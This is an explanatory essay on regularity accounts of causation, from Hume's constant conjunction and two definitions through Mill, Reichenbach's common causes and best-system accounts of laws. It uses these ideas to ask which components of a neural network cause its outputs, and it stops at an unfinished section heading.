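# Regularity accounts of causation and the causes of a model's outputs

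## The terms needed to ask what causes a model's output

On a regularity account of causation, one event causes another if events of the second kind always follow events of the first kind, and causation is nothing more than this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces the most influential version to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who published it in 1739. Many philosophers object that the account counts too many things as causes. In a standard example, a storm always follows a fall of the mercury in a barometer. The account would count the fall as a cause of the storm, but a drop in atmospheric pressure produces both, and forcing the mercury down by hand would not change the weather.

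A similar question arises about artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Suppose an investigator finds a part of a language model that is always active just before the model outputs the word "blue" and inactive at all other times. The part may help produce the word, or something earlier in the computation may cause both, as with the barometer and the storm. The record of activity is consistent with either explanation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case, a neuron that is active wherever the word "blue" appears in a text. They would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue only if changing its activity also shifted the model's outputs towards or away from blue-related concepts.

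### Events and conditions

The word "always" in both examples applies to kinds of event. The fall of the mercury at nine o'clock this morning happened only once, so nothing can "always" follow it. Philosophers call a single occurrence an event token and the kind of event it belongs to an event type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the difference with two claims. "The drought caused the famine" concerns one drought and one famine, while "drowsy driving causes crashes" concerns drowsy driving in general. The general claim can be true even if one drowsy driver got home safely and another crashed because of ice.

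In a network, an event token is the activity of one part while the model processes one piece of text on one occasion. The event type is activity of that part on any text. Investigators have to choose their types by deciding how much activity counts as "active" and which outputs count as the same. The choice matters because a type such as "this neuron is active" may group together occasions that have little else in common. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human.

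A condition is sufficient for something if the thing is present whenever the condition is, and necessary if the thing is never present without it. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and using the key is necessary for opening a locked door without force. Under the supposition above, a fall of the mercury is sufficient for a storm but not necessary, because a storm can arrive while the barometer is broken. The activity of the imagined network part is both necessary and sufficient for the output "blue", at least across the inputs that the investigator tried. In a regularity theory, neither term implies that one event compels another. Calling a condition sufficient means only that the other event in fact always follows it.

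An effect can be a sufficient condition for its cause. If using the key is necessary for opening the door, then the open door is sufficient for concluding that someone used the key, although the door's opening did not make anyone use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* distinguishes a "reason why" from a "reason for thinking", using the example of a seminar-goer named Lambert. "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" may be true because his lively, insightful contributions make any seminar good. It may also be true because he can tell which seminars will be good and sits through them in silence. A record of his attendance and the seminars' ratings would look the same in both cases. As in the second case, the falling mercury is a reason for thinking that a storm will come, but no part of the reason why it comes. The network part could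 be part of the reason why the model produces the output, or only a reason for thinking that it will.

### Correlation and common causes

Most patterns have exceptions, and correlation is the useful notion for describing such patterns. Two event types are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were statistically independent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of boxers, who typically do not wear glasses. Anyone who learns that a stranger boxes can predict with some confidence that the stranger sees reasonably well, even though boxing lessons are unlikely to improve anyone's eyesight.

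A common cause is a factor that produces two others, making them occur together even though neither causes the other. Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science whose 1956 book made the idea central to the study of causation, illustrated it with a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady rarely fall ill, but they tend to do so on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes tainted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for this example, which are easiest to follow as counts of nights.

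Suppose the leading man and leading lady eat tainted food before 100 of 1,000 performances. Each has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on the others, so each will be ill on about 170 nights. If their illnesses were statistically independent, both would be ill on about 29 nights. The expected number is 73, made up of 64 tainted nights and 9 others. The correlation disappears when tainted nights and other nights are considered separately. The leading man is ill on 80 per cent of tainted nights and 10 per cent of other nights, whether or not the leading lady is ill. Likewise, given that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is stuck as when it works.

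The troupe also shows why the difference between types and tokens matters, since knowing the common cause behind a correlation does not settle what happened on a given night. When both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is 64 in 73, or about 88 per cent. In the other 9 of every 73 cases, they fell ill separately.

### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Units, or neurons, carry out these steps. According to Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and the bias is −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and adding the bias gives 0.8. A common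 nonlinear function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.8. If the inputs were 0, 2 and 0, the total would be −2.2 and the activation would be zero.

Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A trained network's weights stay fixed while its activations change from input to input, so observing the network at work means recording its activations. A unit is "active" on an input when its activation for that input is well above zero.

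Before a language model processes text, a preliminary step cuts the text into words or pieces of words and converts each into a list of numbers. (Engineers call these pieces tokens too, but they are unrelated to event tokens.) Most current language models are transformers, in which every position in the text has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through all the layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a block of ordinary units then transforms what has accumulated at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the initial numbers for that piece of text and everything the heads and blocks have added so far.

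A component is any identifiable part of this computation, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer's state at one position, or a direction in that state. A direction is another weighted sum. It uses fixed weights to combine the numbers in the state into a single number, which may be high on some inputs and low on others.

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. After "The sky is", "blue" might have a logit of 9, "grey" 7 and "piano" −3. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities, and a word with a higher logit always gets a higher probability. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list, and that list is the sum of what the components added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) concludes from this that an investigator can split a logit into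 direct contributions, one from each component.

The barometer cannot affect the weather, whereas almost every component of a transformer adds something to a total on which the output depends. We therefore need to ask whether what a component adds makes any difference to the output under study. This depends only partly on the component's direct contribution to the logit, because later components also take what it added as input and may amplify or cancel it.

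The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word. For each weight, the procedure works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions over a large amount of text, the predictions become good. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights towards other targets, such as answers that people prefer. Developers specify how a model learns but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not what it learns. For example, no line of the program assigns a component to the colour blue, so people can discover that a component has that role only after training.

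An investigator with full access to a language model can read every weight and activation exactly. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that even a complete mathematical description of the model, a single giant function built from an enormous sequence of steps, would not on its own explain why the model behaves as it does in a specific context.

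### Causes in the world and causes in the model

People who ask about causes in a trained model may want to know whether the model has learned what causes what in the world, for instance that low pressure brings storms and falling mercury in a barometer does not, or whether a given component of the model helps produce a given output. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A forecasting model might predict storms from barometer readings alone. The components that carry the reading would be real causes of its forecast, since changing them would change the forecast, but the model would have learned only a correlation between readings and storms. Conversely, a language model might answer correctly that falling pressure causes storms, while some component that is active every time it gives this answer contributes nothing to it.

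Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems, argue that users easily move from the question about the model to the question about the world. They cite a neuroradiology study in which BERT, an early language model, assigned scanning protocols. Heatmaps marked certain words as most important to its choices, and removing those words made its performance much worse. Expert reviewers nevertheless found that the heatmaps often missed the clinically decisive concepts and emphasised generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues leave open whether the model relied on the wrong words, and so had learned the wrong things about medicine, or the heatmaps gave a false or incomplete picture of a model that relied on better ones. In the second case, the removal test may have been too narrow to expose the problem.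 A physician who looks only at the heatmap cannot tell which explanation is correct.

The problem in the barometer case also arises inside a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers activations at one layer that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. These activations might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. For example, if the earlier layers encode the mention of a weapon, that could cause the refusal by one route and the activations by another. The observations show that refusal can be predicted from this layer, but not that the layer computes it.

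Both questions arise because observation shows only which things occur together. A network that learns from a fixed collection of records is given cases as they happened to occur, such as boxers with good eyesight and barometer readings that accompany storms. The standard methods for learning from such records assume that new cases will come from the same source as the old ones, and giving boxing lessons to short-sighted people would break that assumption. An investigator who only records a model's activations has the same kind of data, about components and outputs. But the investigator can also intervene, as a student of the weather seldom can, by setting an activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run as before. Hume was concerned with what can be learned from observation, and he held that constant conjunction, in which events of one type always follow events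 of another, is all that anyone ever observes of a cause and its effect.

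## Hume on constant conjunction and the habit of expectation

Hume reached this conclusion by asking where people get the idea of a cause. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another seems to think that the second ball had to move, not just that it moved after the first touched it. Hume called this necessity "necessary connexion", and in the first book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he looked for the experience that could have produced the idea. He traced it to a habit of the observer and based his definitions of cause on that finding.

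### Ideas as copies of impressions

The search depends on Hume's principle about where ideas come from, which commentators call the copy principle. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions, which include sensations, passions and emotions, and ideas, the fainter images of these that people have when they think. People have an impression of red when they see it in sunshine and an idea of red when they think of it in the dark. The mind can combine simple ideas into complex ones that match nothing it has experienced, such as a city with gold pavements and ruby walls, but every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it exactly represents.

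As evidence, Hume challenges doubters to find a simple idea without a matching impression. He observes that the impression comes first, since people give a child the idea of scarlet by showing the child something scarlet. People born blind have no ideas of colour, and nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. Hume admits an exception, a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. He thinks this man could notice the gap in a row of samples and imagine the missing shade, but he sets the case aside as too unusual to overturn the rule.

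The exception for the missing shade doesn't easily extend to the idea of necessity, because the man has seen similar shades, whereas Hume goes on to argue that the senses supply nothing like necessity. He does allow for impressions that arise inside the mind, such as the aversion or fear that remembering a pain can produce. He calls these impressions of reflection.

### What one collision shows

In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, Hume begins with things that people already call causes and effects. He finds no quality that they all share, so he looks for a relation between cause and effect, and finds two. The first is contiguity, meaning that the cause and effect are next to each other in space and time or that a chain of contiguous causes links them. The second is that the cause comes before the effect.

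Hume is tentative about both conditions. He accepts contiguity for the time being, as the general opinion. He defends priority by arguing that if one cause could be simultaneous with its effect, all causes would have to be, and the succession of causes in the world would collapse into a single moment. He asks readers who find this unconvincing to assume priority anyway, since the matter is of little importance.

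Contiguity and priority are not enough for causation, because a thing can be next to and before another without causing it. For example, a player may cough beside the table just before a ball drops into the pocket. The missing element is necessary connexion. Defining a cause as something that "produces" an effect does not supply it, since "produces" is only another word for "causes".

In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume argues that however closely an observer watches one ball touch another and the other move, the observer perceives no further tie between the two. *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, his shorter restatement of 1748, adds that if people could perceive a power in the cause, they could predict the effect the first time they saw the cause. In the *Enquiry*'s fourth section, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume argues that Adam,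 seeing water for the first time, could not infer from its fluidity and transparency that it could suffocate him. Likewise, someone new to billiards could imagine the first ball bouncing straight back, or both balls stopping dead, as easily as the second ball moving.

Hume rejects the view of some philosophers that people feel power directly when they move their own limbs. He argues that people learn what the will can do from experience, as they learn everything else. Only experience teaches them that they can move their fingers at will but not their liver. Someone newly struck by palsy who tries to move the affected leg feels as much in command of it as a healthy person does. The will also acts on the leg through muscles and nerves that most people know nothing about, so they can hardly be feeling how it works. Followers of Descartes located all power in God, but Hume answers that an idea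 of divine power would need an impression too.

### What repetition adds

Hume then temporarily sets this question aside and asks why people infer effects from causes. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, he uses the example of flame and heat. People remember that heat accompanied flame in every past instance. They call the flame the cause and expect heat when they next see a flame. Hume here introduces constant conjunction as a third relation, in addition to contiguity and priority.

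The inference assumes that new cases will resemble old ones, and Hume argues that reasoning cannot justify this assumption. Proof is impossible because a change in the course of nature is conceivable without contradiction. Arguments from experience cannot justify the assumption either, because they already rely on it. Saying that flames have a power to heat does not help, because past experience shows at most that the flames observed had the power then, not that the next thing that looks like a flame will have it. Hume concludes that people make the inference out of custom, or habit. In *Of the probability of causes*, he adds that the habit forms by degrees and gains force from each instance.

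Hume argues that we get the idea of necessity only after seeing many similar collisions, so it must come from something that repetition changes. Repetition reveals nothing new in the balls, since each collision looks like the first. It also produces nothing new in them, since today's collision would have gone the same way had last year's never happened. It changes only the observer, whose mind now passes from the sight of the first ball approaching to the thought of the second ball moving. The observer feels this transition, and that feeling is the impression that the idea of necessity copies. Hume concludes that necessity "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects".

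Hume expected readers to find this absurd and to object that causes would go on operating if no mind existed to think about them. He agrees that objects would still lie next to each other, follow each other and resemble earlier objects. He denies only that we can form an idea of any further connection between them. People think otherwise because the mind tends to "spread itself on external objects", treating its own feeling as a feature of what it observes.

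In *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!*, a study of how scholars have read Hume, Millican (2024) reports another difficulty that the philosopher Edward Craig raised. Hume denies that people get the idea of power from willing an arm to move, because nobody could foresee the movement without experience. But Hume also says that we learn only from experience that the sight of a flame brings the thought of heat, so if the test rules out the will as the source of the idea, it should also rule out this habitual transition. Hume could reply that the idea of necessity copies the feeling of expectation and was never an idea of something that guarantees its effect. This reply is consistent, but it means that most people are wrong about what they have in mind when they say that the ball had to move.

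### Two definitions of cause

Hume closes the argument with two definitions. In the terms of event types and tokens, the first states that an event *c* of type C causes an event *e* of type E if three conditions hold:

1. *c* is contiguous with *e* in space and time.
2. *c* happens before *e*.
3. An event of type E follows every event of type C, with the same contiguity and priority.

This is the simplest regularity theory, and it refers to neither powers nor observers. Hume writes of "objects resembling" the cause instead of "type C", the term in the third condition, and he does not say how close the resemblance must be. Any two events resemble each other in some respect, so the third condition has no definite meaning until someone chooses the types.

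Hume's second definition of cause keeps contiguity and priority but replaces constant conjunction with a habit of mind. On this definition, a cause is an object so united with another that thinking of the first leads the mind to think of the second, and seeing the first leads it to form a livelier idea of the second, which amounts to expecting it.

The regularity definition and the habit definition can identify different causes. Suppose that deep inside a planet no one has visited, gas is always released after two minerals meet. Their meeting causes the release under the regularity definition, but not under the habit definition, because nobody has observed the pattern and come to expect the gas. Now suppose that a man has eaten oysters four times, always from the same dirty kitchen, and fallen ill each time. The sight of an oyster makes him expect illness, so oysters count as the cause under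 the habit definition. They don't under the regularity definition, because most people who eat oysters stay well.

Hume nevertheless says each definition presents "a different view of the same object". He concedes that a reader might call both definitions defective because they describe a cause through things outside it, such as other events or an observer's thoughts. He says he knows of no better one.

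### The counterfactual version in the *Enquiry*

The *Enquiry* repeats both definitions in shorter form and leaves out contiguity. After the regularity definition, Hume adds what he presents as a rewording: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, and it does not mean the same as the regularity definition.

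Suppose a boy throws a stone at a thin window, and such glass always breaks after a stone of that weight hits it at that speed. A second boy stands ready to throw if the first does not. The first boy's throw satisfies the regularity definition, but the window would have broken without it. Conversely, a driver who crashes while drowsy might not have crashed if awake, even though many drowsy drivers get home safely.

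The regularity definition makes the cause sufficient for the effect, whereas the counterfactual definition makes it necessary in the particular case. In the *Treatise*, Hume also held that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. Then no event of type E ever occurs without one of type C, which brings the two definitions closer. They still differ, because a pattern in what happened does not determine what would have happened. For example, even if a falling barometer had preceded every storm in history, keeping the mercury from falling would not have prevented any of them.

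Hume seems not to have thought of the counterfactual as a separate theory. Soon afterwards he says that when people call the vibration of a string the cause of a sound, they can mean only that similar sounds have followed all similar vibrations, or that the mind anticipates the sound when the vibration appears.

### Eight rules for finding causes

Immediately after the definitions in the *Treatise*, Hume gives practical advice in a short section titled *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*. He says that "any thing may produce any thing", so only experience can show what causes what, and he offers eight rules for learning from it. The first three restate the regularity definition: cause and effect must be contiguous, the cause must come first, and there must be a constant union between them.

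Under Hume's fourth rule, the same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect never comes from any other cause. People learn this rule from general experience. It lets them extend the result of one clear experiment to every similar case, without waiting for the repetition that first gave them the idea of a cause.

The fifth and sixth rules follow from the fourth. The fifth says that when different things have the same effect, the cause must be a quality they share. If wood, coal and oil all warm a room, an investigator should look for what they have in common. The sixth says that when two similar things have different effects, the cause of the difference must be something that differs between them. If one of two seedlings from the same tray wilts, the investigator should look for something that happened only to that seedling.

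The seventh rule is that when an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces a proportionate part of the effect. Hume warns against drawing this conclusion from a few trials, since moderate warmth gives pleasure but more heat eventually gives pain. The eighth rule is that a thing that exists complete for some time without producing an effect cannot be the only cause of that effect. For example, gunpowder that has sat in a barrel for a year also needs a spark to explode.

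The sixth rule is the most useful in the barometer case. Suppose the mercury falls on two days and a storm follows on only one of them. The fall cannot explain the difference, because it happened on both days. An investigator might discover that the air pressure had dropped on the stormy day, while on the other day someone had tampered with the instrument. The comparison would then suggest that the drop in pressure caused the storm. But it requires a day on which the fall or the storm occurs without the other. If the records contain no such day, the investigator cannot apply the sixth rule, and the fall satisfies the first three.

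Hume recognised part of this difficulty. He calls rules of this kind easy to invent but "extremely difficult in their application", because every phenomenon comes with many circumstances. Investigators have to separate out the superfluous ones by running new experiments to check whether each circumstance of the first experiment was essential. Hume is therefore recommending more than waiting for regularities to appear, but the regularity definition itself does not distinguish patterns produced by experiment from patterns merely observed.

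### Did Hume see the problem of common causes?

Hume knew that two things can go together because a third produces both. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he lists the ways a relation of cause and effect can support an inference, and writes that heat and light are "collateral effects of fire". Someone who sees the light may infer the heat, though neither causes the other. In the *Treatise*, he also says that when people find two objects always together or always apart, they conclude that "some secret cause" unites or separates them.

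Hume does not treat common causes as a problem for his definition in either remark. In the passage on fire, he is arguing that inferences about unobserved facts rest on causation, and he uses joint effects as one more example. He does not ask whether light meets the conditions for being a cause of heat. If light and heat arrive together, the priority condition excludes light as the cause. But a person approaching a bonfire at night sees the light well before feeling any warmth, and if the types are "light from a bonfire" and "warmth felt on reaching it", the light always comes first. Only the contiguity condition could then exclude the light, and the *Enquiry*'s definition omits that condition.

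Elsewhere Hume concludes from his definitions that there is no real distinction between a cause and an "occasion" of an effect. If the occasion involves constant conjunction, he writes, "'tis a real cause", and otherwise it is no relation at all. This rules out a sign that always precedes an event without helping to cause it.

Hume's own reasoning has the same gap. When he argues for the copy principle, he starts from the constant conjunction of simple impressions and simple ideas. He rules out chance and concludes that one kind depends on the other. He decides which by asking which comes first, and never considers that something else might produce both. His further evidence from people born blind does not exclude this possibility. If working eyes produced impressions of colour and, a little later and by a separate route, ideas of colour, people born blind would lack both, as Hume reports.

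Hume therefore had the notion of joint effects, and his sixth rule can reveal them when the right cases occur. He did not see that one joint effect could satisfy his definition of a cause of the other.

### What Hume meant by his definitions

Hume's two definitions pick out different events, so they cannot both state exactly what a cause is, and scholars disagree about what he was doing with them. On the traditional reading, he was a regularity theorist. Millican defends this reading, which scholars had largely abandoned, and relies mainly on how Hume uses the definitions after stating them. Hume's eight rules test for constant conjunction, not for anyone's habits. When he introduces the rules, he describes constant conjunction as that "on which the relation of cause and effect totally depends". Later in the *Treatise*, he considers the argument that matter in motion could not cause thoughts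 because the two are so unlike. He answers that changes in the body regularly accompany changes in thought, and that this is enough for causation, since constant conjunction is "the very essence of cause and effect".

On this reading, the habit definition explains where the idea of a cause comes from, and the regularity definition gives the test for applying it. Millican finds the same pattern in Hume's ethics, where one definition of virtue refers to a feeling of approval and another to the useful or agreeable qualities that prompt it.

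The obvious objection to the regularity reading is that Hume places necessity in the mind in several paragraphs. If necessity is essential to causation and exists only in observers, causation cannot consist just of patterns in the world. Millican replies that Hume later also gives two definitions of necessity, one as constant conjunction and one as the mind's inference, so necessity has an objective sense too. He lists twenty passages that support the regularity reading and argues that scholars have neglected them. Helen Beebee's 2006 book on Hume and causation quotes two of the twenty, but quotes thirty times from the ten paragraphs that place necessity in the mind. The *Enquiry* contains nothing like those paragraphs, and in 1775 Hume asked readers to treat it and his other later pieces as the only statement of his philosophy. Millican concedes that Hume never properly explains how an account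 of people's habits becomes a standard for correcting them.

Beebee (2011), in *Hume's Two Definitions*, argues that each definition describes a way people come to judge that one thing caused another, and that neither says what causation is. The main evidence is Hume's introduction to the definitions, in which he presents causation "either as a comparison of two ideas, or as an association betwixt them". Someone who has watched many billiard shots makes the judgement automatically, by association. Beebee's example of comparison comes from graduate school, when Beebee sometimes had uncontrollably shaking hands. Beebee considered nerves and cold as causes, but remembered episodes without either. Large amounts of coffee had preceded every remembered episode, so Beebee concluded that coffee was the cause, despite never having formed a habit of expecting shaking hands after drinking it.

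If the definitions describe two routes to a judgement, it does not matter that they cover different cases. But this reading requires Beebee to take "definition" loosely, although Hume says he is giving "a precise definition of cause and effect". Beebee also takes "constant conjunction" to mean conjunction that someone has observed. This fits the passages about how people learn, but it fits less well with Hume's rules for knowing when objects "really are" causes and effects, because that phrase suggests there is a fact that judgements can get right or wrong.

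Other scholars, including John Wright and Galen Strawson in the 1980s, think that Hume believed in real powers in objects and denied only that anyone can understand them. Much of their evidence comes from the *Enquiry*. In Section 4, Hume writes that nature conceals the powers on which the influence of objects depends, and he refers to the "secret powers" by which bread nourishes. In Section 7, he regrets that no definition can point out the circumstance in a cause "which gives it a connexion with its effect", as if there were one. According to Millican, Strawson takes such a power to be something that would let anyone who detected it infer the effect without experience. Hume could refer to it indirectly, as whatever makes objects behave regularly, without having an idea copied from an impression of it.

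Hume's text also contains evidence against this reading. In a note to the passage on bread, he says that he is using "power" in "a loose and popular sense" and refers readers to the later section for a more accurate account. In the *Treatise*, he allows that objects may have unknown qualities, and that people may call these powers if they please, but a regularity theorist can accept this too. The strongest evidence, to which Millican gives great weight, is in Hume's discussion of free will. Some of Hume's opponents held that physical events have a kind of necessity that human actions lack. He answers that they would have to show that they have an idea of something in matter beyond constant conjunction and the mind's inference, and that they cannot. If Hume thought that people could refer to a hidden power without such an idea, he would have to allow his opponents to do so too, and his argument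 would fail.

In 1990, Simon Blackburn proposed another reading, on which calling events causally connected expresses a settled readiness to infer one from the other. People can adjust that readiness in light of evidence without describing any extra fact about the events. Millican objects that Hume sharply contrasts causal judgements with moral judgements, whereas Blackburn models the first on the second.

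The regularity reading best explains the passages where Hume decides whether something is a cause, because there he relies on constant conjunction alone. But it also commits him to the strong claim that any pattern that meets the three conditions is a case of causation, no matter how it came about.

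## Regularities that hold by accident and the appeal to laws of nature

A critic can refute that claim with a single pattern that meets Hume's three conditions but is plainly not causal. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, offered the succession of night and day. Every night so far has been followed immediately by a day. According to Kistler (2024) in *Metaphysics of Causation*, Reid found it absurd that, on Hume's account, night must cause day and day must cause night.

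A defender of Hume might answer that the pattern will one day fail, because the definition covers future nights as well as past ones and the Earth will not last for ever. If the Earth ends while Edinburgh is dark, no day will follow the last night there, so by the definition night was never a cause of day in Edinburgh. But if the Earth ends at noon in Edinburgh, a day will have followed every night there, and each night will count as the cause of the next day. Whether last night caused this morning surely can't depend on the hour at which the Earth ends.

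Night and day alternate only because of the way the solar system happens to be arranged. Philosophers call a true generalisation that is not a law of nature an accidental regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* shows how hard it is to tell the two apart by comparing a pair of statements:

- No sphere of gold is a mile or more across.
- No sphere of uranium is a mile or more across.

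The statements "no gold sphere is a mile wide" and "no uranium sphere is a mile wide" are both very probably true of the whole history of the universe. But a gold sphere of that size is missing only because neither people nor nature has made one, whereas uranium has a critical mass, above which a chain reaction would destroy the sphere long before it grew that large. The statement about uranium is arguably a law and the one about gold is an accident, although their wording does not reveal the difference. We also can't identify accidents by checking whether they mention a particular place, as "everyone in this room is seated" does. The gold statement mentions no place, while Galileo's law of free fall is about bodies near the Earth.

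Neither statement describes one event following another. They matter here because a regularity theorist who wants to exclude night as a cause of day must say that only some regularities count, and the gold statement shows that being true everywhere and always is not enough for a regularity to count.

### Types that are too narrow or too odd

The requirement of constant conjunction excludes many coincidences. Fenton-Glynn, in *Causation*, takes an example from the film *Saving Private Ryan*. Captain Miller fires his last pistol bullet at a German tank, and it hits immediately before an aircraft's bomb destroys the tank. The shot meets the conditions of contiguity and priority, but it fails constant conjunction because Miller has already hit the tank five times without an explosion following.

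This verdict depends on putting all six shots in one type. If the type is "a bullet striking a tank at exactly this angle, speed and spot", it may have only one member in all of history. Since an explosion followed that bullet, an explosion followed every bullet of the type. Fenton-Glynn imagines a rare isotope, unobtanium-352, of which only one atom ever exists. The atom decays right beside Lincoln just before he delivers the Gettysburg Address. A famous speech then follows every decay of unobtanium-352, so the decay counts as a cause of the speech. Kistler makes the general point that if a description F fits only one event, and that event is also G, then "every F is G" is trivially true.

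Requiring several instances would exclude these cases, but it would also exclude genuine causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* attributes this difficulty to Bertrand Russell. Assassins often miss, so "a shot at the president" is not always followed by a death. To remove the exceptions, the description must include the wind, the aim, the president's posture and everything else that could have made a difference. Once it is full enough to guarantee the death, it probably fits only one occasion, and the shot would then not count as a cause.

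Another remedy is to forbid descriptions that name particular things. Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, considers a garden belonging to a man called Smith, in which all the fruit are apples. The rule excludes "All the fruit in Smith's garden are apples" because it names Smith. But we could replace the name with a property so complicated that only Smith's garden happens to have it. The new statement would name no one and still be true, but it seems no more like a law than the original.

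The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that types can be problematic even when they have many instances. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two have different implications for emeralds first examined from 2100 on. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, but the record of past emeralds cannot be the reason for preferring one type to the other, since it is the same for both.

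Goodman concluded that only "lawlike" statements, those that would be laws if they were true, gain support from their instances. If he were right, we could recognise an accidental regularity by its failure to support predictions. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter offered a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on laws discusses. A room contains a hundred men, and the first fifty you ask say they are third sons. You would reasonably expect the same of the next man, perhaps suspecting that someone had invited only third sons, even though "all the men in this room are third sons" would not be a law.

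### Mill's unconditional sequences

John Stuart Mill, who developed Hume's account, thought that Reid's objection worked only against a careless statement of it. In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, Mill (1843) requires the sequence of cause and effect to be unconditional as well as invariable, meaning that the effect must follow "whatever supposition we may make in regard to all other things".

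Night fails this test because day follows it only if the sun rises. If the sun stopped rising, which the laws of matter may well permit, the night could last for ever. But whenever the sun is above the horizon and still shining, with nothing opaque in the way, it is day, whether or not a night came before. Mill concludes that these conditions cause day and that night is no part of the cause. He treats the Earth's motion around the sun in the same way. Each stage regularly follows the one before, but only as long as the sun's attraction and the Earth's own forward motion continue to combine as they do now.

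Mill anticipates the complaint that nobody can observe what would happen under every supposition. He answers that people learn from experience which sequences are conditional, and that every clear day provides a crucial experiment showing that the sun causes daylight. Sunrises alone could not show this, since a night came before every sunrise anyone has seen. But Mill also says that people learn early that a bright enough body gives light whether or not it was dark before. They can learn this from lamps and fires and apply it to the sun.

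His answer explains how we find out that a sequence is unconditional, but not what makes it so. Dorst and Lange, in *The Necessity of Accidents*, describe a widely held view close to Mill's, on which a law would still have held under every supposition consistent with the laws, while an accident would have failed under some of them. Suppose all the coins in my pocket are silver-coloured. That would have been false if I had put a penny in there a moment ago. But if the force on a moving body had been twice as great, Newton's second law would still have given its acceleration.

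A regularity theorist can accept this as a description of laws but cannot use it to define them. The theory allows only facts about what actually happens, and the pocket never held a penny. The theorist must first find the laws among the actual regularities, then use them to work out what would have happened otherwise.

### Laws as parts of the best summary

Mill suggested how to do this. Frank Ramsey in 1928 and David Lewis in 1973 developed his suggestion into what philosophers now call the best-system account. Ramsey thought that even people who knew everything would want to organise their knowledge by choosing a few general statements as axioms and deducing the rest from them.

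A deductive system consists of axioms and all the theorems that follow from them. Only systems whose statements are all true are candidates. A system is stronger if it implies more truths and simpler if, other things being equal, it has fewer axioms. Each virtue is easy to achieve at the other's expense. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, compares three systems for an imaginary world of charged particles and electromagnetic fields. One lists what is at every point of space and time, which makes it extremely informative but far too long. Another contains only the statement "Things exist", which is simple but implies almost nothing. The third consists of Maxwell's equations for the fields and a law for the force on a charge. It implies far more than "Things exist" and is far shorter than the list, so it is the best of the three, and its axioms are that world's fundamental laws.

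Several systems might tie for best, so Lewis counted a generalisation as a law only if it is an axiom or theorem of every system that achieves the best balance. The uranium statement is a law by this standard, but the gold one is not. Quantum theory explains so much that it plausibly belongs to any best system. Combined with truths about the nature of uranium, it arguably implies that no uranium sphere is a mile wide, so the system contains the uranium statement without an extra axiom.

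Nothing in the same physics limits the size of a gold sphere, so the gold statement would have to be added as a separate axiom. This would make the system a little more complicated and rule out only spheres that never existed. Adding a list of every piece of gold in the universe, from which the statement could be deduced, would complicate the system far more. The best system therefore leaves the statement out, so it is true only by accident.

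The same reasoning applies to night and day. The laws of motion, gravity and light permit a planet that always keeps one face towards its star, with endless night on the other side, so they do not imply that day always follows night. Fenton-Glynn hopes that the decay of the unobtanium atom will be excluded in the same way, and points out that adding this requirement does not mean abandoning regularities, because on Lewis's account a law is a regularity. But ordinary causal claims, such as that aspirin relieves pain, must then rest on generalisations that the laws imply, and it is far from obvious that they all do.

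The requirement also fails to exclude some non-causal patterns. Under the law of the pendulum, the period, or time of a full swing, is proportional to the square root of the length. As Kistler observes, the period is certainly not a cause of the length, although each can be calculated from the other. Laws can also guarantee that two effects of a common cause occur together, even though neither causes the other.

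### Whose standard of simplicity?

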